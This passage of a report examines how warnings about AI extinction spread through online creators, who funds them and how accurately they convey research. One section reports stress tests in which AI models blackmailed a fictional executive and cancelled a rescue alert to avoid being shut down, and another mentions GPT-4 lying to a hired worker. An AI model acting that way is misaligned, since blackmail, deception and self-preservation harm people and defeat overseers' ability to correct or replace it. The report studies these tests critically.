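This second objection makes a big difference to the numbers. Without the memes, the adopting side shrinks by 43 percent and the ratio falls from three to one to about 1.7 to one. Extinction's share rises only from about 2 to about 3 percent, so it remains a minor topic with or without them. Hall himself says the ratio doesn't show that people feel positive about AI, and that sentiment is a crude thing to measure. His evidence is better on what creators post and what the sites show people than on what anyone believes.

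A study at the University of California, Davis, may eventually help with the first objection. According to the university, the sociologist Tina Law is building a database of more than 50,000 YouTube videos about AI, posted between 2019 and 2025. She will analyse the comments, images and transcripts to find out what information is available, who counts as an expert, how they explain AI and how viewers respond.

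Law has only first impressions so far. She has found explainers on machine learning, advice on starting a business with AI, and videos about AI that are themselves entirely AI-generated. Some explainers come from companies such as Google, and she sees a conflict of interest if these influence whether the public thinks AI needs regulation. Her team is still hand-labelling a small sample that it will use to classify the rest automatically, so it does not yet have a figure for extinction to compare with Hall's.

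### The audience for AI-risk channels

Species is large for a channel devoted to AI risk, with more than 300,000 subscribers. Dylan Page, the news creator British respondents named most often in the Reuters survey, has 19 million followers on TikTok, about sixty times as many.

Subscriber counts are a poor guide to how many people a channel reaches. Some subscribers stop watching, and most viewers of a successful video may never subscribe, as with Trazzi's clip of Eric Schmidt. View counts can overstate the number of people reached because one person can watch more than once, as Hank Green urged his followers to do.

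The total also doesn't show who is watching. Janet Oganah of JatGPT, for example, has a mostly female audience. Even if her following is smaller than a big interview show's, she can help anyone who wants the subject to reach people beyond the disproportionately male audience for news podcasts. Her viewers also came for practical advice about AI and jobs, and were not already worried about superintelligence.

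Shapira, Miles, Floyd and Trazzi all appeal to people already interested in AI risk. The same few thousand enthusiasts could easily follow several of these channels, so adding up the subscriber numbers would count many people more than once. A new viewer of a general channel like Green's probably widens the audience more than another subscriber to a specialist one.

### How the feed chooses viewers

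According to Pew Research Center, 69 percent of people who regularly get news from influencers mostly happen to come across it rather than seek it out. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share is 77 percent. On YouTube and TikTok, what people come across depends largely on a recommendation system.

Recommendation systems predict what a person will watch next from what that person and people with similar habits have watched, skipped and liked. If the first viewers of a new video click on it and keep watching, the systems tend to offer it to more people like them. If those viewers leave after a few seconds, the systems offer it to fewer. Creators can choose a video's title and opening but not who is offered it, and two people who follow the same channel may see quite different videos from it.

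Recommendations help AI-risk creators reach people who would never search for the subject. Pew Research Center's *Young Adults and the Future of News* (2025) found that only 15 percent of adults under 30 follow the news all or most of the time. A recommended clip can reach the other 85 percent while they are looking for something else. Oganah's plan to lead viewers from everyday tips to existential questions depends on this, but if the people who liked her tips skip the clips about extinction, TikTok has a reason to stop showing them such clips.

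The system also tends to recommend more on the subject to people who have already shown interest in it. Someone who finishes one interview with Yudkowsky will probably be shown others and may come to feel that everybody is talking about extinction, while a user of the same app who skips the first clip may never see a second and may think that hardly anybody is.

People can't easily tell when this is happening to them. In the Media Insight Project's poll, 62 percent said the news they saw from creators contained an even mix of views similar to and different from their own. Only 22 percent said the views were mostly similar, rising to 30 percent among people aged 18 to 34. But respondents were judging what had appeared in their feeds and couldn't know what had been left out.

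Older people are the largest group that these channels miss, and in the United States they are also the most likely to vote. Television would reach many of them, since 74 percent of Americans over 65 get news from it at least once a day, while more TikTok clips would reach few. When Coxon went on CNN the day after his post, he could reach many people whom Trazzi, Oganah and Floyd could not.

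## Who pays for it, and is the audience told?

Groups on both sides of the AI debate now pay people who already have an audience. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel from 2025 and early 2026 got just over 8,000 views in total, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, while one video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million. Viewers can't always tell when a creator has been paid.

### What each kind of income rewards

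Creators who live on advertising earn more from whatever people click on and keep watching. Spartz told a Berkeley audience about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. He said it flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and then it reached 10 million views. Small specialist shows such as Doom Debates earn very little from advertising.

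Subscriptions and donations reward a creator for keeping existing supporters happy. This can lead to audience capture, a gradual drift towards whatever those supporters already like. Donations can also come mostly from a single patron, as with Shapira, who received about three quarters of his from one person.

AI companies pay creators well for sponsorships. Aftermath, citing CNBC, reports that Microsoft and Google have paid creators $400,000 to $600,000 for partnerships lasting several months. Megan Lieu, who makes videos about business, said her biggest sponsorship was with Anthropic, though she didn't say how much it paid. These deals mostly advertise products and have nothing to do with extinction risk, but a creator who hopes for another one has a reason to soften any criticism of the company.

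Funders award grants for good applications and then for the results they want to see. A team on an employer's budget doesn't need to please advertisers or apply for grants, but the employer has to decide what counts as success. The AI in Context team, which 80,000 Hours pays, admitted that it hadn't settled on a final measure and didn't know how much impact it was having.

### The money behind the warnings

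ControlAI wants an international ban on developing superintelligence. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, and his co-authors Amadori and Alfour estimate in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that the group would need about $50 million a year to have a real chance of getting one in the next few years. Miotti says there is a "massive awareness gap" and that people get much of their information from creators. For 2025, ControlAI counted 14 videos made with creators who together had more than 20 million subscribers.

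ControlAI sometimes helps write the content it pays for or supports. Miotti worked on the script of a Rational Animations video about AI progress with one of the channel's own writers, and ControlAI gave extensive feedback on drafts. The channel explained this in *RA x ControlAI video*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, whose community has long funded work on AI risk. The post is unusually frank, but it helps YouTube viewers only if the video discloses this too.

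The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, had funded 30 projects through its media accelerator by April 2026. It planned to spend $100,000 a month, and a year of that spending would pay for two or three of Microsoft's or Google's larger deals with creators. FLI's *Digital Media Accelerator* invites proposals for explainers, newsletters, podcasts and daily TikTok news, especially from people who will cover AI safety repeatedly. Since September 2026 it has given priority to the industry's "race-to-replace", harmful incidents and loss of control, so applicants know which subjects FLI wants covered. The published terms don't mention approving scripts, and they require every funded creator to disclose the support "in a manner appropriate for their platform".

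The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also buys advertising directly. It describes its campaign, Protect What's Human, as part of a movement for "commonsense regulation". The campaign cost $8 million, according to *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu about who is making people anxious over AI. Huxiu also found a recruitment page where the public relations firm People First sought builders, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans to make content.

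The Frame Fellowship trains creators but doesn't commission particular videos. It pays fellows a stipend and covers their flights, housing and meals, according to its listing, *The Frame Fellowship*. ControlAI was a partner in the first round, according to one applicant's request for travel money on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects. Frame's co-founder reports in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* that 11 fellows made more than 260 pieces of content between January and March 2026, with an estimated 7 million views.

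Frame required 60 percent of this output to concern AI's effects on society, but the rule did not prescribe a conclusion. A video about automation at work would count, and so, presumably, would one arguing that fears of extinction are overblown. But the mentors included Miles, Spartz, Shapira of Doom Debates and the AI in Context team, all of whom are worried about AI. About 60 percent of the fellows later got funding or contracts from groups such as FLI and ControlAI. One of them, Mateus De Sousa, got a job with Seismic, which promotes concern about AI, and a year's funding from FLI. If the likeliest next employers all hold the same view, fellows have a reason to adopt it without being told to.

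The second round brought fellows closer to these organisations. Frame Fellowship's *Meet the fellows* introduces 14 people, several of whom were to make content with particular groups, including the Center for AI Safety. Frame has also offered to "embed" fellows in organisations to amplify those organisations' messages. A creator who does this for an advocacy group does much the same job as a press officer, and viewers should be told.

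### Hank Green and SciShow

Green has about 32 million subscribers across his YouTube channels, according to Fortune (2026). ControlAI sponsored "We've Lost Control of AI", an episode on his educational channel SciShow. The episode got 1.8 million views, and its description encouraged viewers to use ControlAI's tools for contacting politicians.

*Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (fromjason.xyz, 2025) objects strongly to the SciShow episode. It argues that when a reviewer talks about iPads and then stops to sell a screen protector, the review and the advertisement are separate, but in the SciShow episode, "The video itself is the advertisement." The distinction is sound, because people can skip an ad break but can't separate a sponsor's message from an episode about the sponsor's cause. Viewers of such an episode need to know who paid for it and whether the sponsor chose the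 subject or approved the script.

Green read out a well-known one-sentence statement on AI risk but left out the word "extinction", which is a small clue about who wrote the script. The blogger suspected a tactic to worry viewers enough to click on the link without making them ask too many questions. But ControlAI prides itself in its *2025 Impact report* on telling lawmakers about the danger "without mincing words", and the page it sent viewers to used "extinction" three times. If ControlAI had dictated the script, it would probably have included the word, so SciShow may have softened the message itself.

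When asked about the deal, Green said he wants viewers to hear a variety of views. He pointed to the unsponsored interviews on his personal channel, with guests including Soares and Senator Bernie Sanders. He also said he doubted that AI would kill us, which a man who had sold his opinion would be unlikely to say. But someone who watched only the sponsored episode didn't see the other interviews, and his doubt would have been most useful in that episode.

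Green's interview with Soares makes it harder to attribute the content of the SciShow episode to sponsorship. The interview came out before the episode and had no sponsor, and the blogger thought Green was "gushing" over his guest. If the blogger is right, Green was already receptive to Soares's views.

Carl Brown, who makes the channel Internet of Bugs, said that ControlAI had approached him too, and that it seemed to be acting as a propaganda arm of the AI industry. This is hard to believe because ControlAI wants to ban what the leading companies are trying to build, although the blogger argues that the licences it supports would help those companies by eliminating open-source rivals. The blogger's more serious complaint is about ControlAI's own funders, whom the blogger couldn't identify, even though viewers could find out that ControlAI had paid SciShow.

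Kurzgesagt, a science animation channel, is also criticized in *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, a video by a software developer. A grant applicant on Manifund estimated that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had been giving Kurzgesagt about $2 million a year for videos on many subjects. He didn't know the exact terms, and a general grant is weak evidence of who shaped any one video.

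### Five thousand dollars a TikTok

The best-funded group on the other side is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections). Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that the super PAC had raised $100 million and was setting up a nonprofit, Build American AI, to campaign for federal rather than state regulation. The nonprofit planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising within months, and the law doesn't require it to name its donors.

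In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that Build American AI was recruiting influencers through a marketing agency called SM4. She knew because SM4 had invited her to take part. The agency was offering, for example, $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, quoted her report at length in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026).

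The sample script had creators say that they had "just learned" China was trying hard to beat the United States, and that it might get their children's data. In an earlier phase, lifestyle influencers had praised American AI in videos about family life. Two of them, Megan Linke and Uche Madson, labelled their posts as advertisements but didn't name the advertiser. Neither replied to WIRED. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* says other creators turned the work down because they were uncomfortable with the focus on China.

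Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who head Leading the Future, had told Axios when they launched the nonprofit that they would "aggressively highlight the opportunities AI creates for workers and communities" and challenge misinformation from ideological groups. That aim is legitimate, and plenty of people sincerely worry about China, but Madson's 412,000 followers had no way of knowing that a political group with industry backing had paid for what sounded like a mother's own opinion.

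The network does something similar on television. Its affiliate American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress in Texas. The advertisement praised him as a "MAGA warrior" and didn't mention AI.

### Following the links

A larger and less transparent set of campaigns came to light on 16 November 2026. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* concluded that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money through a marketing firm called Urban Legend to promote articles about AI. The investigator, Philip Dowdell, noticed that their shortened links passed through the same tracking address before reaching the article. Urban Legend appeared in some of the final web addresses as the source of the click. According to earlier reporting by WIRED, the firm pays creators for each click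 or sign-up, so it has to know whose link a reader used.

Dowdell found at least two dozen campaigns about AI. Most either attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended the Trump administration's policy on chips and China, including Nvidia's sales there. Only three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI. Most posts gave no sign that anyone had paid for them, though one carried an ad label and named Build American AI. Urban Legend declined to comment.

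The shared links are good evidence of a common tracking system, but much weaker evidence of who the clients were. One of the influencers had openly advertised the firm's sign-up page. No contract or invoice connects Nvidia to the posts, and it would be odd for a group linked to OpenAI's president to pay for attacks on OpenAI, so several clients with different aims were probably involved. Radauskas (2026) repeated the findings the next day in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, written for the security site Cybernews.

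Model Republic has its own interest, since it belongs to The Midas Project, a watchdog that criticises AI companies and was to make videos with one of Frame's second group of fellows. The links are still real, and Dowdell published his data so that others could check them.

### When the company owns the show

An AI company can also buy a show outright. In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily talk show about the technology business, and promised that the hosts would keep editorial control. 80,000 Hours also owns a show, AI in Context. Both owners have a stake in the debate and could change a show they disliked. Anyone can look up who owns either show, but someone who sees a short clip may not think to.

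Some hosts have their own stake in the debate and need no sponsor. All-In's hosts are wealthy technology investors, and Sacks has started his own super PAC. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* describes an episode in which the fund manager Gavin Baker told them that opposition to data centres was starting to look like a campaign funded by the Chinese Communist Party. The theory has spread among wealthy investors despite a lack of evidence. Investors who accuse protesters of having hidden funding need as much proof as bloggers who accuse ControlAI of it.

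### What the rules require

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission expects anyone who endorses something to disclose a "material connection" with the advertiser, clearly and conspicuously. The connection can be money, free travel, a job or anything else that might affect how much weight people give the endorsement. The rule was written for commerce, but it defines a product broadly enough to include a company or a whole industry, so it clearly covers a paid video praising Claude. It is less clear whether it covers a paid video about beating China, because Build American AI could call that political opinion. ControlAI could say the same about a paid video warning of extinction.

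The Federal Election Commission regulates campaign spending but has no specific rule requiring influencers to tell their followers about payments. Some platforms are stricter. TikTok doesn't let creators take money for political content, according to FOMO Daily's *AI money is moving from the lab to the voter’s feed*. The $5,000 videos might well have broken that policy, if TikTok counted them as political.

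British rules have similar limits. The Advertising Standards Authority requires advertisements to be obviously identifiable, and it treats an influencer's post as an advertisement if somebody paid for it and had some control over it. Consumer law requires disclosure even if the payer had no control, but it deals with businesses promoting products. The Authority's code also exempts material whose main purpose is to influence an election or referendum.

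Neither country's rules deal clearly with grants and fellowships. A creator might spend eight weeks in housing that Frame pays for, then go home and make a video on loss of control that no one ordered and that sells nothing. A creator who hopes for an FLI grant next year has no payment to disclose, although the hope could influence her as much as a payment would. FLI's own terms fill part of this gap for people it has already funded.

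A video about national AI policy can be properly labeled "Ad" without viewers learning who paid for it, which is what they would most like to know. The same label is enough on a video about face cream, because viewers can see what is for sale.

NBC News handled a comparable problem better. The Tarbell Center, a journalism charity that FLI partly funds, paid the salary of an NBC reporter who covered claims that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence opponents, including FLI. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, NBC disclosed both funding links in the reporter's article. Any creator could make a similar disclosure in two sentences.

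### One standard for both camps

The worst known offer to promote warnings about AI went to Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist with a popular YouTube channel. According to Huxiu's retelling of her video of 5 September 2026, she said a lobbying firm had offered her a high fee to say that AI would soon destroy humanity. The firm wouldn't name its client and had already written the script, including the papers she should cite and the fear she should show on camera. She refused. She named nobody and there is no payment to trace, so her account can't show how common such offers are. She also says that people pay for optimism about AI and that most deals of either kind stay secret.

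| Arrangement | What the audience could learn | Who supplied the message |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI and SciShow | The sponsor's name | Unclear |
| ControlAI and Rational Animations | Details in a forum post | The channel's writer and ControlAI's founder |
| FLI's accelerator | FLI's support, if creators follow its terms | Creators, on subjects FLI prefers |
| Build American AI and two lifestyle influencers | That the post was an ad, but not whose | Creators, in a campaign with sample lines |
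| Urban Legend's AI campaigns | Usually nothing | Influencers, linking to chosen articles |
| Offer to Hossenfelder | Nothing about the client, even for her | The lobbying firm |

The known funders of warnings have been more open than the known funders of pro-industry posts, for practical rather than moral reasons. ControlAI and FLI want the publicity, while a message about "Team USA" works better if it seems to come from an ordinary parent. The firm that approached Hossenfelder also wanted to disguise the source of its message, though it was promoting the opposite view.

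### Are the warnings manufactured?

In the cases with a clear history, people who warn about AI were usually concerned before they were paid for it. Miles was explaining alignment years before FLI had an accelerator, and Sherman started For Humanity on his own after reading a magazine article. Frame's co-founder turned down a six-figure consulting job after reading AI 2027. These cases are evidence against applying Huxiu's argument, that money produces much of the public's fear of AI and its optimism too, to the people who make the warnings.

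Statements made to funders are less useful as evidence of what commentators believe, because people asking for money have a reason to sound convinced. One video maker wrote in Manifund's *Videos covering AI news and politics* that he believed the case for extinction risk was "incredibly simple", and he may well have meant it.

Funders don't need to change anyone's mind, though, because they can pay people who already agree with them to work full-time. De Sousa's average views rose from 20,000 to 200,000 per video during his fellowship, and FLI's money then let him continue for a year. Equally sincere creators who think extinction is a distraction may find fewer grants and so reach the public less often. Paying influencers who really do worry about China works the same way. Giving creators a line such as "I just learned", as Build American AI did in its sample wording, is different because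 the line sounds like a personal experience.

Paid promotion is a small part of what people have seen about extinction from AI. The 11 Frame fellows got an estimated 7 million views in eight weeks. Coxon's resignation post got more than 20 times as many in two days, and he lost his shares by leaving Anthropic when he did.

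## How accurate and fair is it?

People who sincerely believe in a danger can still misreport the evidence for it. Drew Spartz's Species video, whose views rose sharply when he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in its title, is a good test. Anthropic published its experiment in detail, including the code, so anyone can check the video against it.

### From a simulated emergency to "murder"

In June 2025 Anthropic reported tests of 16 AI models from several companies. Willison describes the tests in *Agentic Misalignment*, a post on his software blog. Each model handled email for a made-up company, usually with a goal such as serving American interests. The model learned from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to wipe and replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. Of the five models in Anthropic's main chart, DeepSeek-R1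 did so least often, in 79 percent.

The researchers then tested a more extreme scenario, in which an accident has trapped Johnson in an overheated server room that is running out of oxygen, and an automatic alert is about to call the emergency services. The model can cancel the alert, and one email supplies the override code with a warning that using it may affect the safety of anyone inside. Anthropic ran this 100 times per model. It excluded models that cancelled the alert more than 1 percent of the time when the scenario gave them no reason to let Johnson die, and charted the results for ten models.

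| Model | Cancelled the alert | What Spartz told viewers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | over 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 93% | over 90%, as "Claude Sonnet" |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | over 90%, as "Gemini" |
| Grok 3 Beta | 85% | no figure |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | no figure |
| Claude Opus 4 | 65% | over half |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | over half |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | no figure |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 7% | no figure |
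| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0% | no figure |

The figures Spartz gave are close to Anthropic's, but he chose the alarming ones. The model he called "Claude Sonnet" was the oldest of three versions. The next version never cancelled the alert, and the newest cancelled it in 22 percent of runs. He mentioned none of the three models that usually let the rescue go ahead.

Spartz's wording is a bigger problem. Playing in the World Game's *AI's go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025), a blog post with a transcript of the video, quotes him as saying that an AI "literally tried to murder a company employee", although there was no employee. Spartz did call the experiment a "sting operation" and described the scenario, but he also called the prompts "totally neutral" and said the researchers hadn't even hinted at blackmail. In fact, the researchers had deliberately blocked every ethical way for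 the models to reach their goals. They also warned of a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model may use a striking detail because somebody put it there.

Spartz left out Anthropic's caveats about the server-room test. Anthropic labelled the test "highly unrealistic" on its chart, and Fortune (2025) quotes the company as calling the set-up "extremely contrived". The company also said that models preferred ethical options when they had any, and that it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

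Spartz didn't entirely invent the word "murder". Willison found that Anthropic's researchers had a folder called "murder" in their code and had labelled one revision "better murder prompt". The claim Spartz added to the title also had a basis in the video. *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*, a reference list that seems to preserve an earlier title, places the line about attempted murder 16 seconds in. So the new title fairly described a video that described the experiment badly.

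Other people's versions varied in how much context they kept. Fox 29's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* had a dramatic headline too, but the article included a section on what researchers didn't know. In Asmongold TV's *AI just tried to kill someone to avoid shutdown*, a streamer watches the Species video and concludes that this is "actually happening now". People who saw only his title couldn't tell that the "someone" was fictional.

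### What did the experiment show?

Salib (2025), a law professor, takes the results seriously in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*. Salib points out that earlier experimenters had told models that nothing mattered except their goal, while Anthropic's prompts were gentler and sometimes set no goal at all. No model resorted to blackmail in control runs with no threat of replacement, which is good evidence that the threat changed what the models did.

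The blackmail study doesn't show how often a model would resort to blackmail at a real company. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, make this objection to it and similar studies in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compare such research to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when trainers unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. They also think a menacing story can make an ordinary result look sinister. A model may waver when it gets conflicting instructions about shutting down, but it may also waver when it has to recommend one dessert after learning that another is better. They want better experiments because they take the risk seriously.

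They also object to saying that a model "knows" or is "willing", words Spartz uses freely. Such language may do less harm than they fear. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 815 Americans, most of whom read articles about AI with or without human-like wording. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions after one sitting. A separate packet of articles on AI's dangers did change people's views, so leaving out Anthropic's caveats probably matters more than saying that Claude "knew" something.

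Spartz told viewers that models behave this way because they have become clever enough to find that cheating works, and because a system that gets switched off can't achieve its goal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found a more ordinary cause in Anthropic's models. The company had trained Claude 4 to behave well mostly on conversations, with hardly any examples of it using tools such as email. When the test gave it an inbox and a dilemma, Claude seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted like an AI in science fiction.

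According to The Next Web (2026), Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, and every Claude model since have scored zero on this test. The result is less reassuring for Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic had trained it on similar scenarios, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can improve a model's score without fixing the underlying problem. Spartz couldn't have known this in 2025, but people who find his video now still hear that these are "the very same models that you use today".

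Anthropic, too, wanted its blackmail exercise to be dramatic. A member of its alignment team, quoted in Willison (2026), said the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". Spartz repeated the dramatic results but left out most of the caveats Anthropic had published with them.

### Asking a chatbot for the odds

In 2024 the British actor Stephen Fry narrated a 16-minute video about a "$100 billion plan" with a 70 percent risk of killing everyone. On-screen text in the video attributed the "70% chance of extinction" to two chatbots, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The culture site Open Culture repeated the figure in its headline, *Stephen Fry Explains Why Artificial Intelligence Has a “70% Risk of Killing Us All”* (2024).

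A critic on a forum where many members worry about AI risk thought it irresponsible to present these answers as evidence. The narration mentioned that a newer model had put the risk of extinction at only 40 to 50 percent. When someone asked the model to be completely honest, blunt and realistic, it gave humanity a 30 to 40 percent chance of survival, so the change in wording raised the estimated risk by about 20 points, to 60 to 70 percent. The critic also found a chat log in which the user had asked for a more "creative, conversational, entertaining, blunt, short answer".

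Chatbots have no special data on human extinction. They learn from what people have written, and their answers depend on the question. A percentage from a chatbot can show how the chatbot responds to a prompt, but the figure is not an independent estimate.

Other forum members liked the video more. One found surprisingly few errors, but objected to the claim that OpenAI had broken a promise not to work with the military. He said the company had changed its terms of use but had never made such a promise. Another, who had only listened to the audio and so had not seen the chatbots' figures on screen, called it the best introduction for lay people in any format. The critic said that the forum had only praised the video until then, and would have attacked an equally misleading video that argued the opposite.

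### A podcast corrects the press

In August 2025 many news outlets reported that an MIT study had found that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, checked the report and found that it did not show this. In an April 2026 episode, he explains that 60 percent of the organisations had investigated custom AI tools, 20 percent had piloted one, and 5 percent had put one into successful use. Most of the supposed failures had therefore never run a pilot, and a quarter of the organisations that had run one succeeded.

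The definition of success was also strict. A tool had to have a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, so one that broke even counted as a failure. Meanwhile, staff at more than 90 percent of the companies were using ordinary chatbots for work.

*Fortune*'s original article said the research drew on 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, but Wiblin found 52 interviews and 153 survey responses. Journalists had to request the report through an online form, so few could have checked it when the story spread. The researchers were developing or selling AI agents, the kind of product they recommended, and didn't disclose this as a conflict of interest.

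This is careful work, and Wiblin admits that the report itself misdescribed its figures, so the press didn't invent the mistake. He points out that 5 percent of 52 interviews is only two or three companies. But his own figure, the 25 percent success rate he calls "very impressive", is fragile too, because it depends on the same companies.

80,000 Hours also advertised the episode more aggressively than Wiblin's script justified. In the show notes, it calls the statistic "100% wrong" and says this was no accident. The title refers to a "hidden agenda", but in the episode Wiblin says he is sure the authors believe in what they are building. Another listing of the episode, *AI doesn't work*, has a milder title about "the story behind the stat", so the team may have made the title more provocative, much as Spartz did.

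The correction also suited 80,000 Hours, which wants people to take powerful AI seriously, because the statistic suggested that AI doesn't work. That doesn't affect the arithmetic, and people with other interests reached a similar verdict. Marketing AI Institute's *That Viral MIT Study Claiming 95% of AI Pilots Fail?* told readers not to believe the hype. The host of SuperDataScience, another AI podcast, asked whether the figure was true, then said that 40 percent of firms ran pilots and 5 percent reached production, which would mean that one pilot in eight succeeded rather than one in twenty.

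### Where the errors come from

The pressure to exaggerate in titles is well documented. Spartz has described it, and AI in Context openly tests its thumbnails for clicks. One hit can't prove that the word "murder" brought in the 10 million views, because YouTube's recommendations may have changed for other reasons. But Spartz believes it did, so he has a reason to do it again.

There is much less evidence of audience capture. People usually infer it from political and lifestyle creators, whose incentives are similar. The closest example on an AI channel is Spartz's move from industry news to stories about AI takeovers. He told the Berkeley audience that stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The change could be a response to his viewers, but it could equally reflect his own view of how to teach. Shapira is a partial counterexample, since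 his audience would presumably accept a higher P(doom), yet he has kept his at about 50 percent and moved the date back.

Many guests and sources come from one small circle. Summerfield and colleagues found that a small, overlapping group in a tight-knit community wrote most of the papers on AI scheming. A host who interviews three of them may think that three independent experts agree. It is harder to show that this has caused a particular error, since people who know each other can still be right.

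Some hosts admit that they can't check technical claims, as Adams did on Bankless before the Yudkowsky interview. In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, Shapira suggests that human brains store meaning in much the same way as language models, as long lists of numbers. He then says he is no expert in linear algebra or neuroscience, and has been repeating the idea for a couple of years, waiting for someone to correct him. He had also asked an AI, which answered that he was plausibly right. He did well to tell listeners this, but a chatbot's answer is no better evidence here than in the Fry video.

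Traditional media make similar mistakes, even though newsrooms have editors who can check a story. Summerfield and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 lied to a worker it had hired online. They note that journalists and researchers who retold the story often omitted that a researcher had suggested the hiring site and browsed the web for the model.

### Sceptics and optimists

All-In co-host David Sacks said on television that the researchers in the blackmail experiment rewrote the prompt more than 200 times to get a headline, and that the model was following "a form of instruction", according to Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*. The article gives no source for the 200 rewrites. Sacks is right that the researchers designed a situation in which blackmail was the obvious move. But nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, and Claude Opus 4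 still resorted to blackmail in 37 percent of runs after being explicitly told not to use personal affairs as leverage.

Betsy Atkins, who chairs a Google Cloud advisory board, made the opposite mistake on the same network when she said that every model had "burrowed into systems" it wasn't authorised to enter. But in the blackmail test, Anthropic had given the models access to the emails.

After Coxon's warning in September 2026, the computer scientist and podcaster Cal Newport stated in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI are "not able to create superintelligent AI". He was as certain as any of the people he was answering. Claiming that something can't happen requires as much evidence as claiming that it will, and the typical researcher in the large 2023 survey was far less sure.

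The Daily Wire fairly objected that Coxon's post never explained how an AI would get from hacking a website to destroying humanity. It then asked whether he had an "ulterior motive". The most obvious one would be money, but Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned.

Dismissive shows also choose friendly guests. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna host Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast that mocks claims about AI. Their episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) reviews a panel on extinction that Senator Bernie Sanders organised. The show notes call the panel a stop on Sanders's "descent into doomerism". The guest is a fellow critic, and, as in Shapira's reaction episodes, none of the people being criticised are there to respond.

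Some sceptics think it is wrong to give both sides a hearing. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) objects to a documentary that puts the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li alongside Yudkowsky, whom Weiss-Blatt describes as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. He did write it, but he has also worked on AI risk for many years, which is why the film-makers wanted him. False balance is a fault when the evidence overwhelmingly favours one side. But people disagree about how strong the evidence on extinction from AI is, so she can't assume the answer in order to decide who should speak.

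### Are the warnings advertising?

Coxon says that his post is "not a marketing stunt", and Serazio, a professor of communication, doesn't accuse him of lying. But Serazio thinks a sincere warning can still help to sell the product, because a technology that could wipe out civilisation also seems able to handle routine tasks such as email. That sales effect would matter most to companies that want investors to value them at a trillion dollars.

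AI companies' paid advertisements don't seem to rely on fear. Serazio studied more than 70 commercials and describes their themes as efficiency and helping entrepreneurs. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that the companies were "in full panic" because they feared the public disliked AI, and that they didn't know how to promote its benefits amid so many horror stories. That is hard to reconcile with a deliberate plan to frighten customers. The same warnings could still impress investors while putting off the public.

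The charge is even weaker against creators who want to stop the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI safety advocates don't raise the alarm to help the laboratories. Their warnings could still have the effect Serazio describes, whatever their motives, but showing this would require evidence that people who hear the warnings become more eager to buy or invest in AI, which Serazio's commercials can't provide.

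### Fear, despair and violence

Shapira doesn't mind being called a fearmonger. He told Eneasz and Steven that fearmongering "gets a bad rap" and that somebody has to deliver the fear. Eneasz replied that he had seen people become convinced of doom and then find it harder to live their lives. Shapira asked whether Eneasz would snap his fingers if that would make 95 percent of the world's population wake up with a P(doom) of 95 percent. "Honestly, I might not," said Eneasz, who largely shares Shapira's view of the danger.

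Both men had only personal experience to go on, and it would take experiments to show how often warnings lead to despair rather than action. Causing fear can be fair, as when a doctor gives bad news, but it is unfair when the speaker makes the danger look better established than it is, as Spartz did by telling viewers about a "literal" murder attempt.

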